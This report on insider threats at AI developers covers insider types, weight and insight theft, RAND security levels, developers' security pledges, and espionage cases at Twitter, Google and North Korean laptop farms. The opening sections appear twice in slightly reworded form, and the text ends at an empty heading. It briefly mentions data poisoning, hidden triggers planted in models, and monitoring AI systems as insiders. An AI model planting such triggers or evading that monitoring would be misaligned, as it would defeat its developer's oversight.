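# Insider threats at AI developers: trusted staff, access control and ignored warnings

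## What an insider threat is, and what an AI developer has to protect

An insider threat is the risk that someone an organisation trusts with access will harm it through that access, knowingly or not. For AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, the main worry is that an employee or contractor will pass valuable technology or information to a foreign state or a competitor. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies, and probably from others that never disclosed it. Not every such theft needs an insider. An insider can also do damage without taking anything, for instance by poisoning the data a model learns from.

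### Who counts as an insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider broadly in *Defining Insider Threats*, as any person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, cleaners with badges and people who have left. It also includes anyone who knows the organisation's strategy and future plans, even without a login to anything sensitive. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, so most staff never become insiders in this sense.

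CISA's definition is more useful for designing controls, because a developer has to decide what a cleaner can access before anyone knows whether the cleaner is a problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide* reported that the agency revised its longer guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, adding material on remote work, AI and employees who leave on bad terms.

People who cause harm from inside differ in what they want and in whether they know they are doing it. Martin and Mercer treat intent and outside influence as separate questions, which is useful, since someone can act quite deliberately and still be under pressure. Most of what an AI developer has to worry about falls under five types:

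- The insider directed by a state, who takes instructions from outside. Martin and Mercer think that insiders whom a capable outside actor recruits and directs can do the most harm.
- The self-starting thief, who decides alone to take something, usually for money or a better career, and may only look for a buyer afterwards.
- The disgruntled employee, who wants to get even over a missed promotion or a dismissal. This person may prefer sabotage or a leak to theft.
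- The coerced insider, who knows the act is wrong and does it under threat.
- The careless insider, who means no harm. CISA separates negligence (knowing the rule and ignoring it) from plain accident, such as sending a document to the wrong address.

The risk from carelessness is easy to underrate compared with espionage. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the defences of AI developers, lists several lapses in spring 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A misconfigured content management system leaked information about an unannounced model, Mythos Preview, and the company mistakenly exposed source code for its Claude Code application. In April, according to press reports that the essay relies on, an unauthorised group used access meant for a contractor to reach Mythos Preview itself.

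Some real cases are hard to classify. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets stole them for China's benefit. That description alone doesn't settle whether he belongs to the first type or the second, because a person can steal for a state's benefit on his own initiative, without a handler or orders.

Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after joining, and that fewer joined with hostile intentions already formed. Infiltrators may be undercounted, since a well-trained one is presumably less likely to be discovered. Even so, the finding is a good reason not to rely on hiring checks alone.

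### Why an insider is a different problem from a hacker

An outsider who wants a developer's secrets must first find a software flaw, steal a password or get past a guard, and each attempt gives the defender something to notice. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) contrasts outsiders with insiders, who begin with legitimate credentials and familiarity with the systems. Insiders may also know which activity the security team checks, and some have authority over colleagues who might otherwise question them. Martin and Mercer add that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gave them.

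The harder problem is that theft looks like ordinary work. A researcher who copies a codebase to a new machine, reads another team's design notes and works late before a deadline is probably doing her job, but a thief would do the same things. They differ in purpose, which access logs don't record, and any rule strict enough to stop the thief will also get in the researcher's way.

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, points out that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who take over an employee's account or device, so they are useful even if a company employs no spies. It is less clear how well they work against actual insiders. Martin and Mercer, who come from the personnel security field, call it immature compared with cyber security and say that many of its established practices are supported by only limited evidence.

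### Three kinds of asset

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the cost of training and needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

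Model weights can run to terabytes, so moving them takes time and visibly increases network traffic, which helps the defender. It also helps that most work with a model doesn't require a readable copy of the weights, so a developer can keep them in a few guarded places. An insider could still steal them by transferring them over the network, carrying a storage device out of a building, or taking a forgotten copy. In *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk, Thiergart said that researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights.

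Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to train better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes among them new architectures, ways of cleaning data and cheap steps after training that make a model much more useful. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. These insights are held in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of the most important are so small that a cap on how much data can leave a system does not protect them. Experts at a workshop for the study said that an idea on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

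The two assets are also useful to different thieves. Anyone who can run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen insight doesn't provide a model to run, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. States and rival developers have these resources. Small criminal groups mostly don't, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they could sell the insight to someone who does.

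The third kind of asset is information about plans, partnerships and government dealings, such as what the company will release and when, whom it is negotiating with, and what it has told officials. Some of this is now more than commercially sensitive. *AI Security Priorities* observes that developers increasingly handle classified information in their work with government agencies. Much of the information passes by word of mouth, so an insider can take it by remembering or recording a meeting, without moving a file across the company's network boundary. The person best placed to do so might be an assistant or a member of the policy team who has no access to the model weights. RAND's two frameworks, one for weights and one for insights, don't set levels of protection for this kind of asset, so developers have less guidance on protecting it.

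### RAND's five security levels

Most people in the field use the security scale from RAND's 2024 report on model weights, which drew on interviews with about thirty experts. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably withstand, and includes all the measures of the levels below.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | What the level assumes about insiders |
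|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No insider programme; basic security training for new staff, and access limited to what each job needs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Insiders fall outside the threat model, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | First level to cover insiders; it requires an insider threat programme and outside testers who also try insider attacks |
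| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state agencies | A more advanced insider programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Supervised physical access for everyone, and protection for individuals who handle sensitive material |

It would be easy to read SL3 as "safe against insiders", and I think many summaries leave that impression.

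## What an insider threat is, and what an AI developer has to protect

An insider threat is the risk that someone an organisation trusts with access will use it in a way that harms the organisation, knowingly or not. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, worry mainly that an employee or contractor will pass valuable technology or information to a foreign state or a competitor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies, and probably from others that never disclosed it, though not every such theft needs an insider. Insiders can also do damage without taking anything, such as by poisoning training data or planting hidden triggers in a model, both of which are listed in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

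### Who counts as an insider

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider broadly as any person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, cleaners with a badge and people who have left. It also includes anyone who knows the organisation's strategy and future plans, even if they can't log in to anything sensitive. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, so most staff never become insiders in this sense.

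CISA's definition is more useful for designing controls, because a developer has to decide what a cleaner can reach before anyone knows whether the cleaner is a problem. The agency revised its longer insider threat guide on 9 September 2026, adding material on remote work, AI and employees who leave on bad terms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide*.

People who cause harm from inside differ in what they want and in whether they know they are doing it. Martin and Mercer treat intent and outside influence as separate questions, which is useful, since someone can act quite deliberately and still be under pressure. Most of what an AI developer has to worry about falls under five types:

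- The insider directed by a state, who takes instructions from outside. Martin and Mercer think that insiders whom a capable outside actor recruits and directs can do the most harm.
- The self-starting thief, who decides alone to take something, usually for money or a better career, and may only look for a buyer afterwards.
- The disgruntled employee, who wants to get even over a missed promotion or a dismissal. This person may prefer sabotage or a leak to theft.
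- The coerced insider, who knows the act is wrong and does it under threat.
- The careless insider, who means no harm. CISA separates negligence (knowing the rule and ignoring it) from plain accident, such as sending a document to the wrong address.

Carelessness can also expose what a developer needs to protect, though it is easy to underrate next to espionage. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on developers' defences, lists several lapses in spring 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A misconfigured content management system revealed information about a model called Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it, and Anthropic accidentally exposed source code for its Claude Code application. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly used access meant for a contractor to reach Mythos Preview itself.

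Real cases can be hard to classify. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets took them for the benefit of China. A person can steal for a state's benefit without taking orders from it, so that description alone doesn't establish whether he was directed by China or acting alone.

Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after joining, and that fewer joined with hostile intentions. Well-trained infiltrators are presumably less likely to appear in the case files, so known cases may undercount them. Even so, the finding is a good reason not to rely on hiring checks alone.

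### Why an insider is a different problem from a hacker

An outsider who wants a developer's secrets must first find a software flaw, steal a password or get past a guard, and the defender could notice any of these attempts. Insiders start with legitimate credentials and familiarity with the systems, according to the *TrojAI Final Report*. They may also know which activity the security team checks, and some have authority over the colleagues who might otherwise ask questions. Martin and Mercer add that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gave them.

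A harder problem is that theft and ordinary work look alike. A researcher who copies a codebase to a new machine, reads another team's design notes and works late before a deadline is probably doing her job, but a thief would do the same things. They differ in purpose, which access logs don't record. A rule strict enough to stop the thief will usually hinder the researcher too.

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, points out that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who take over an employee's account or device, so they are useful even if a company employs no spies. It is less clear how well they work against actual insiders. Martin and Mercer call personnel security immature compared with cyber security, and say that many of its established practices have only limited evidence behind them.

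### Three kinds of asset

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's restrictions or monitoring. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost. They need only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

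Model weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to spot or block. Most work with a model doesn't require a readable copy of the weights, so a developer can keep them in a few guarded places. An insider could still transfer the weights slowly over the network, carry them out on a storage device, or find a copy that somebody forgot. In *Security*, a conference talk in May 2025, Thiergart said that researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights.

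Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to train better models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) include new architectures, ways of cleaning data and cheap steps after training that make a model much more useful. They note that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. These insights sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of the most important are so small that a cap on how much data can leave a system would not stop them from leaking. Experts at a workshop for the study said that an idea on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

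Stolen weights and stolen insights are useful to different kinds of thieves. Anyone who can run stolen weights can use them immediately. An insight can't be run, but it can improve every model its new owner trains afterwards, provided the owner has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A state or a rival developer may well have these resources. Most small criminal groups won't, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they could sell the insight to someone who does.

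A developer also has to protect its plans, partnerships and government dealings, including what it will release and when, whom it is negotiating with, and what it has told officials. *AI Security Priorities* observes that developers increasingly have to handle classified information in their work with government agencies, so some of this material is sensitive for more than commercial reasons. Much of it passes by word of mouth, and an insider can take it by remembering or recording a meeting, without moving a file outside the company's network. The person best placed to do so might be an assistant or a member of the policy team who has no access to the model weights. RAND has built one framework for protecting weights and another for insights, but neither focuses on plans, so developers have less guidance on protecting them.

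### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for rating these defences has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and comes from RAND's 2024 report on model weights, which drew on interviews with about thirty experts. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system can probably withstand, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Place of insiders |
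|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No insider programme; basic security training for new staff, and access limited to what each job needs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Outside the threat model, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | First level to cover them, with an insider threat programme and outside testers who also try insider attacks |
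| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state agencies | A more advanced insider programme, occasional tests of employees' integrity, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Supervised physical access for everyone, and protection for individuals who handle sensitive material |

SL3 is meant to protect against only some insiders. RAND names disgruntled employees at that level, alongside industrial espionage organisations. It sorts attackers by the resources behind an operation, so an employee recruited or planted by a foreign intelligence service counts as part of a state operation, and defending against that person belongs at SL4 or SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its experts also disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could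 seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

### Where developers stand

Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working towards SL5, estimated on 30 May 2025 that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, though a few might have started on SL4 and some were much lower. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated that no company met SL3. The 2026 estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap* is higher, at roughly SL3 across the leading developers. The essay also credits Anthropic with parts of SL4, such as letting only approved programs run. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but it does this through the network, while SL4 calls for limits in the hardware.

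The gap between the 2025 and 2026 figures may reflect a year's progress or a more lenient assessor. The figures are informed guesses, and Thiergart said that hers was her own estimate and that nobody states such levels publicly. There is less room for dispute about insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that even leading developers have acknowledged that their current security cannot defend against them.

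### What developers have promised about insiders

Anthropic has been the most explicit about which attackers it defends against, and has had the most trouble as a result. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 14 May 2025) set out a security standard called ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. The company committed to being highly protected against most attempts to steal such a model's weights. The attackers in scope included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, including by compromising an insider, were out of scope.

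Anthropic also limited its promise on insiders to robust controls against "basic insider risk", which it defined as risk from an insider who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request it for a limited time, counted as a sophisticated insider and fell outside the standard, as did any insider compromised by a state. Because the distinction depended on access, regardless of skill or motive, a resentful engineer with standing access was "sophisticated", and the promise covered mainly people who had no authorised route to the weights. Before that version, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

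A public dispute followed over whether Anthropic met even this. A critic pointed out that copies of the weights run on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that a corporate espionage team at one of those companies could get physical access to the machines with an executive's backing, and the policy listed such teams among the attackers Anthropic's security would withstand. An Anthropic employee replied that people with authorised access at a cloud provider are insiders too, so the May amendment had excluded them, and he cited CISA's definition in support. The critic had asked between five and fifteen people, none of whom read the policy that way. He estimated that the exclusion covered perhaps 50 to 100 people on his reading and 2,000 to 3,000 on Anthropic's.

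Neither side alleged a theft, and the critic himself estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. CISA's wording favours the employee, since it includes vendors. But most outside readers misunderstand the promise by a factor of about thirty, so it needs clearer wording, which the employee said he would press for.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to alone. The company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, collect logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search those logs for, among other things, worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. Its recommendations for the industry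 are stronger. Anthropic says that, once AI can automate research on a large scale, even malicious insiders with the highest access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe, and that controls should bind everyone up to the chief executive. It also recommends security roughly at SL4.

OpenAI's main commitment of this kind is in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. According to the framework, as quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a model that has reached a "Critical" level of capability, or is forecast to, needs extra safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI releases it. This matters for insider threats because staff are the people who have access to unreleased models. The essay fairly criticizes the details of the extra security as vague or missing.

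Google DeepMind's public position is broader still. Its 2025 policy, like OpenAI's, raises security requirements as models become more capable and claims to protect against both internal and external adversaries, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). An internal adversary could be a resentful engineer or an agent of a foreign service, and these call for very different spending. Some vagueness is reasonable, because a malicious insider could exploit a detailed account of the defences. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns of this and proposes giving such an account to regulators in confidence. Naming the type of insider a policy covers would reveal much less, and Anthropic's 2025 exclusions at least told outsiders what it did not promise to protect against.

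A developer's defensive tasks roughly follow a person's path through the company. Knowing how states place or recruit insiders, the developer first has to check the people it hires and be careful about what they can access in their first months. It then decides who can access the weights and, separately, who can read the code, research notes and plans. After that, it has to monitor the people who already have access and investigate fairly whatever it finds. Finally, it has to make sure that warnings about a trusted colleague or a gap in the controls reach someone who will act on them.

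## How people linked to a state come to hold trusted posts

A state that wants a developer's secrets can recruit or pressure someone who already works there, send an applicant of its own, or accept secrets that a thief offers. All of these people count here as state-linked actors, meaning that a government, or a body it controls, directs, pays, pressures or courts them. For an employer, they differ mainly in when there are signs to notice. An applicant with a stolen identity may give himself away at the interview or when the company ships his laptop, while an engineer whom a foreign official befriends in her third year on the job shows no signs before then.

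### Recruited after hiring: the Twitter case

The most fully documented recruitment of this kind took place at Twitter (now X), where Saudi officials cultivated two employees in 2014 and 2015. The officials wanted user data, which has little to do with AI, but the court files record their approach almost day by day.

Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, joined Twitter in November 2013 to manage partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. He helped celebrities, journalists and officials use the site and dealt with their complaints. According to *United States v. Abouammo*, the appeal court's opinion in his case (Bress and Lee, 2024), half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia. Helping important Saudis was therefore a normal part of his job.

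The approach began with requests of that kind. *Criminal Complaint* (Wu, 2019), the FBI affidavit behind the charges, starts in April 2014, when a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter to verify a news presenter's account. Twitter gave Abouammo the task. In May a business council asked him to arrange an office tour for some Saudi entrepreneurs. The visitors on 13 June included Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. By the next day Binasaker had Abouammo's personal phone number and Skype account, and had asked for help verifying the prince's Twitter account.

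In November Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi marketing company with royal clients, asked Abouammo for an "urgent meeting" about their "mutual interest". On 5 December Binasaker came to London, where Abouammo had been attending a Twitter event, and gave him a Hublot watch that Abouammo later advertised for $42,000. The two men also talked about @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with more than a million followers that accused the royal family of corruption.

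A week later, Abouammo looked up the email address behind that account. He used Profile Viewer, an internal tool that showed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can indicate where a person connects from. Wu lists seven days on which Abouammo opened the account, the last of them 24 February 2015. Abouammo also opened the account of a second critic, who was impersonating a Saudi official. His job gave him no reason to look at private data on either user.

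Binasaker wired $100,000 on 13 February 2015 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. Abouammo resigned in May 2015, and later told FBI agents that "mounting pressure" from his Saudi contacts was one of the reasons. Binasaker sent another $100,000 in July, with an apology for the delay, and a third $100,000 in January 2016. Even without access to the data, Abouammo remained useful because he could pass Saudi requests to former colleagues.

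Investigators did not recover the two men's WhatsApp messages, and nobody found a message in which Abouammo handed over a user's details. The trial judge acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of the handover, but found a significant amount of circumstantial evidence.

#### Ali Alzabarah

Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, had studied computer science in the United States on a Saudi scholarship and worked at Twitter as an engineer who kept the site running. No court has tried him, so this account of his conduct relies on Wu's allegations. Abouammo told the FBI that he had introduced Alzabarah to Saudi officials. According to the affidavit, Almutairi phoned Alzabarah in February 2015, received his CV three days later, and had dinner with him. Almutairi then posted a photograph of the two of them and remarked that Alzabarah was the only Saudi at Twitter. In May Almutairi called again to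 say that the director of the prince's private office, Binasaker, wanted to meet Alzabarah. Alzabarah flew from San Francisco to Washington and stayed for less than twelve hours.

Within a week of returning, Alzabarah began viewing Twitter users' data in bulk. Between 21 May and 18 November 2015 he viewed the data of more than 6,000 users, about 5,500 of them on 14 June alone. Saudi police had filed emergency requests for at least 33 of these accounts. Twitter could lawfully release data in response to such requests when someone's life was in danger. Alzabarah could see more than a request would have produced, including the user's browser details and a log of everything the user had done on the site.

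The evidence that Alzabarah's lookups reached a Saudi official is stronger than the evidence for Abouammo's. Alzabarah looked up four accounts at around midday on 6 June. About five hours later, Binasaker saved a note in his email with details of the same four users. The note included one user's login from that morning, too recent to have come from Twitter's reply to an official request two days before. Twitter had no record of any emergency request for two of the other users.

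A search for debts or unexplained wealth would probably have missed Alzabarah. The affidavit traces no payments to him like those to Abouammo, though he evidently hoped for something in return. In a note on his Apple account, he wondered whether a government reward, apparently one for information about terrorist attacks, might apply to "us". In July, while on leave in Saudi Arabia, he wrote that other people had taken the credit for his work. He wanted a permanent position that would secure his family's future, and he had expected help with a matter concerning his father. When Twitter promoted him in November, he drafted a note thanking Binasaker and saying he was happier about their work together than about the promotion.

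Twitter confronted him on 2 December 2015. The appeal court recounts a *New York Times* report that the company had been warned that Saudi operatives had groomed him. He admitted opening the accounts and said he had done it out of curiosity. Twitter suspended him, kept his laptop and escorted him out of the building at 4:29 p.m. That evening he tried to reach Almutairi and met an associate, whose phone was used to call Binasaker. Calls with the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles went on past midnight. FBI agents were watching him by then, but at about seven the next morning he boarded a plane with his wife and daughter. He resigned by email during the flight.

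Within a month he was using an email address at a charitable foundation that Binasaker ran. Wu alleges that he worked there on a team that monitored and manipulated social media for Saudi Arabia. When the Justice Department announced the charges in *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* (2019), it said Alzabarah and Almutairi were both believed to be in Saudi Arabia.

#### What the courts decided

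FBI agents visited Abouammo at home in Seattle in October 2018. He told them that the watch was worth about $500 and that Binasaker had paid him $100,000 for consulting. When they asked for proof, he went upstairs and created an invoice while they waited.

In August 2022 a jury convicted him on six counts and acquitted him on five other fraud counts. The most important count here was acting as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. Prosecutors must show that the person acted in the United States under a foreign government's or official's direction or control, but not that any particular secret changed hands. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, according to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*.

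In December 2024 the appeal court upheld Abouammo's convictions but threw out the 42-month sentence that press reports still quote. It ordered a new sentencing because the trial court had calculated the victims' loss with an outdated measure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). The case then reached the Supreme Court over the false invoice, which Abouammo had written in Seattle, though prosecutors had tried him in California. In June 2026 the justices ruled unanimously that the trial for falsifying a document must take place where the defendant falsified it, according to *SCOTUS* (2026), a summary of the decision for federal defence lawyers. The ruling overturned the invoice conviction but did not address whether he had acted for Saudi Arabia.

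#### What Twitter could have seen

Abouammo's contact with Saudi officials wasn't suspicious in itself, because it was part of his job at Twitter. An AI developer's partnerships staff are in a similar position when they deal with foreign investors and ministries. Twitter also couldn't see most of the telling evidence, which consisted of a Lebanese bank account, WhatsApp messages and a watch that he never declared, although company policy required staff to report gifts worth more than $100.

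Twitter's access logs recorded that Abouammo, a partnerships manager, opened a critic's account on seven days, and that Alzabarah, an engineer who had opened no accounts for three months, viewed thousands in one day. Neither man's duties required the tool for viewing accounts. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have kept his access from an earlier arrangement. Twitter did not restrict access to people whose work required it until after December 2015. The company could also have found a document about the second critic, with a banner marking it secret, that Binasaker sent to Abouammo's work address.

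#### Recruitment online

Binasaker recruited in person, through an office tour and a trip to London, but a recruiter today may not need to meet the target. Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage* summarises a video by Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the FBI's counterintelligence division. He describes foreign intelligence officers who hide behind online consulting companies and AI-generated personas, so the employee may never realise who the client is. They first commission something harmless, such as a research paper or a policy analysis, and ask for company information only later.

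Recruiting employees as paid consultants suits the theft of algorithmic insights particularly well, because an "overview of current training methods" might contain one, and the recruiter would never have to ask for a file. An employer could notice undeclared outside work or a new client with no history, but it relies heavily on employees to mention these things.

States also recruit through job offers. Lohn (2026) testified to a US congressional commission on China that China uses the Thousand Talents programme and similar schemes to poach people with specialised knowledge. Someone who accepts a post in another country hasn't necessarily stolen anything. The risk to the current employer comes mostly between the offer and the departure, when the person still has access and has a reason to impress the next employer.

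### Pressure through family or duties at home

A government can also pressure people to cooperate. It might threaten a relative, withhold a passport, or remind a citizen abroad of a legal duty. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires citizens to support state intelligence work. In the simplest case, an official learns where a citizen works, contacts the family or waits for the citizen to visit home, and then asks for a small favour. Once the citizen has done the favour, the official can also threaten to reveal it.

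Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) lists employees whose authoritarian home countries pressure them into spying among the threats to AI companies, but gives no example. The closest in the Twitter files is Alzabarah, though his case doesn't fit well. He had a Saudi scholarship, family interests at home, and a father who needed a favour, which gave officials leverage over him. Yet the affidavit alleges no threat, and his own notes suggest he wanted to be closer to the people using him. Abouammo did complain of pressure, but only after he had taken the watch and the first $100,000.

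An employer will rarely see coercion directly. The visible signs, such as distress after a trip home or a sudden request for leave, have many innocent causes. A coerced employee may also be looking for a way out, so the most useful thing a company can offer is probably someone to tell and a credible promise that telling won't end their job or visa. That promise would be hard to keep at present. Alzabarah's first worries when Twitter confronted him were his job and his visa, which Twitter sponsored.

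### Sent or directed before hiring

An applicant may already be taking instructions from a state when they apply for the job. The state may send someone with a suitable background, or recruit a student long before graduation and steer them towards a useful employer. The applicant's name, degree and references can all be real, with only the relationship with the state hidden.

Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, enlisted in the US Army Reserve in 2016 while he was working for an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. On his background form, he denied any contact with a foreign government. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Chinese agent. Bress and Lee cite the appeal ruling in his case, among others, on the foreign-agent law.

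The Army asked the right question but got a false answer, and a private employer usually has even less information. It can check whether a candidate's degree is real and ask who paid for it, but a government scholarship is weak evidence that the candidate would misuse access for that government, because governments fund many students who never do them an improper favour. After hiring, an infiltrator leaves the same kinds of traces as anyone else who misuses access, but might leave fewer because they have had time to prepare.

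### Hired under a false identity

North Korea earns money, and sometimes obtains secrets, by placing workers in remote technology jobs abroad. The workers apply with identities stolen from Americans. The employer sends a laptop to what appears to be the new hire's home, where a paid accomplice plugs it in and lets the worker control it from abroad, so the connection seems to come from the United States. A house full of such machines is known as a laptop farm. Mondaq reports that the FBI's Rozhavsky described the same combination of stolen identities and US-based accomplices as a way foreign actors gain direct access to company data.

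One accomplice can help place workers at hundreds of companies. Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona as part of a scheme that placed workers at more than 300 US companies, used 68 stolen identities and brought in over $17 million. In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. In a separate case, federal prosecutors announced in June 2025 that workers had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies.

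Prosecutors said that an overseas conspirator in that second scheme had also opened files at an unnamed Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and had taken technical data covered by US export controls. The contractor evidently builds military equipment, so the case shows that the method can reach sensitive AI work, but not that it has reached anyone who trains the most capable general models.

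Most of these workers want a salary and don't need to choose an employer for its secrets. A developer that hires remote contractors could take one on by accident, which would give a sanctioned government a foothold even if the worker only planned to collect pay. The employer has the best chance of detecting the scheme early, when the delivery address may not match the one on the identity document, two new hires may share an address, or remote-control software may appear on a laptop in its first week. Office work and a meeting in person make the scheme much harder.

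### Taking material first and finding a backer later

A thief who acts on their own initiative copies valuable files, then founds a company or looks for a job where the files would be useful, and seeks investment or support from a state that wants the technology. The state may never ask where the material came from.

Recruitment of existing staff is the route that has led to a conviction at an AI developer. In January 2026 prosecutors won a conviction against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. According to Axios, the original indictment placed his first thefts shortly after a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer. A private job offer differs from an intelligence officer's instructions, but it can give an employee much the same reason to start copying confidential material.

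An employer could see the copying, and perhaps an undeclared company or unusually frequent travel. There may be no foreign handler, so a programme designed mainly to detect contact with foreign officials could miss the insider.

### Social approaches by outsiders

Some outsiders never gain access themselves but befriend, date or overhear people who have it. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint in October 2026 described a scenario that OpenAI has used to train its staff. In it, a stranger who regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground makes small talk with an OpenAI employee, asks about work, and turns out to be a spy. The report doesn't present this as a confirmed case.

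OpenAI has also told staff a story about a foreign intelligence service that sent a woman, then another woman, and then a young man to the hotel room of a US diplomat in Russia. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings about outsiders. These warnings suggest that three leading developers take the risk seriously, but they don't show how often outsiders have made such attempts.

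The Twitter files contain an alleged social approach that worked. Almutairi took an interest in Alzabarah, had dinner with him, praised him in public as the only Saudi at the company, and about three months later arranged the trip to Washington. Apart from the public photograph, Twitter had almost no way of seeing this unless Alzabarah reported it, and the photograph would have meant little to anyone who didn't know who Almutairi's clients were.

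### Which routes are proved at AI developers

Evidence from other industries is a reasonable guide to what states will try at AI developers. It is less reliable for estimating how often they succeed, because AI developers hold different secrets and have newer security teams.

| Route | Evidence at AI developers | Evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited after hiring | FBI warnings about the method, aimed at companies in general | Proved against Abouammo at Twitter; alleged against Alzabarah |
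| Pressured through family or law | Conjecture | Officials and journalists describe it; the Twitter files fit it only loosely |
| Sent or directed before hiring | Conjecture | Proved against Ji in the US Army Reserve |
| Hired under a false identity | Conjecture for developers of general models | Proved on a large scale; alleged at a defence contractor that makes AI equipment |
| Self-started theft | Proved against Ding at Google | Not needed to establish the route |
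| Social approach | Training scenarios | Alleged in the recruitment of Alzabarah |

The arrest of an OpenAI employee in October 2026 doesn't change any of these entries. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, over a hidden recording device in a company conference room. They did not charge him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, as his lawyer pointed out to the *Journal*.

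### The claim that spies are already inside

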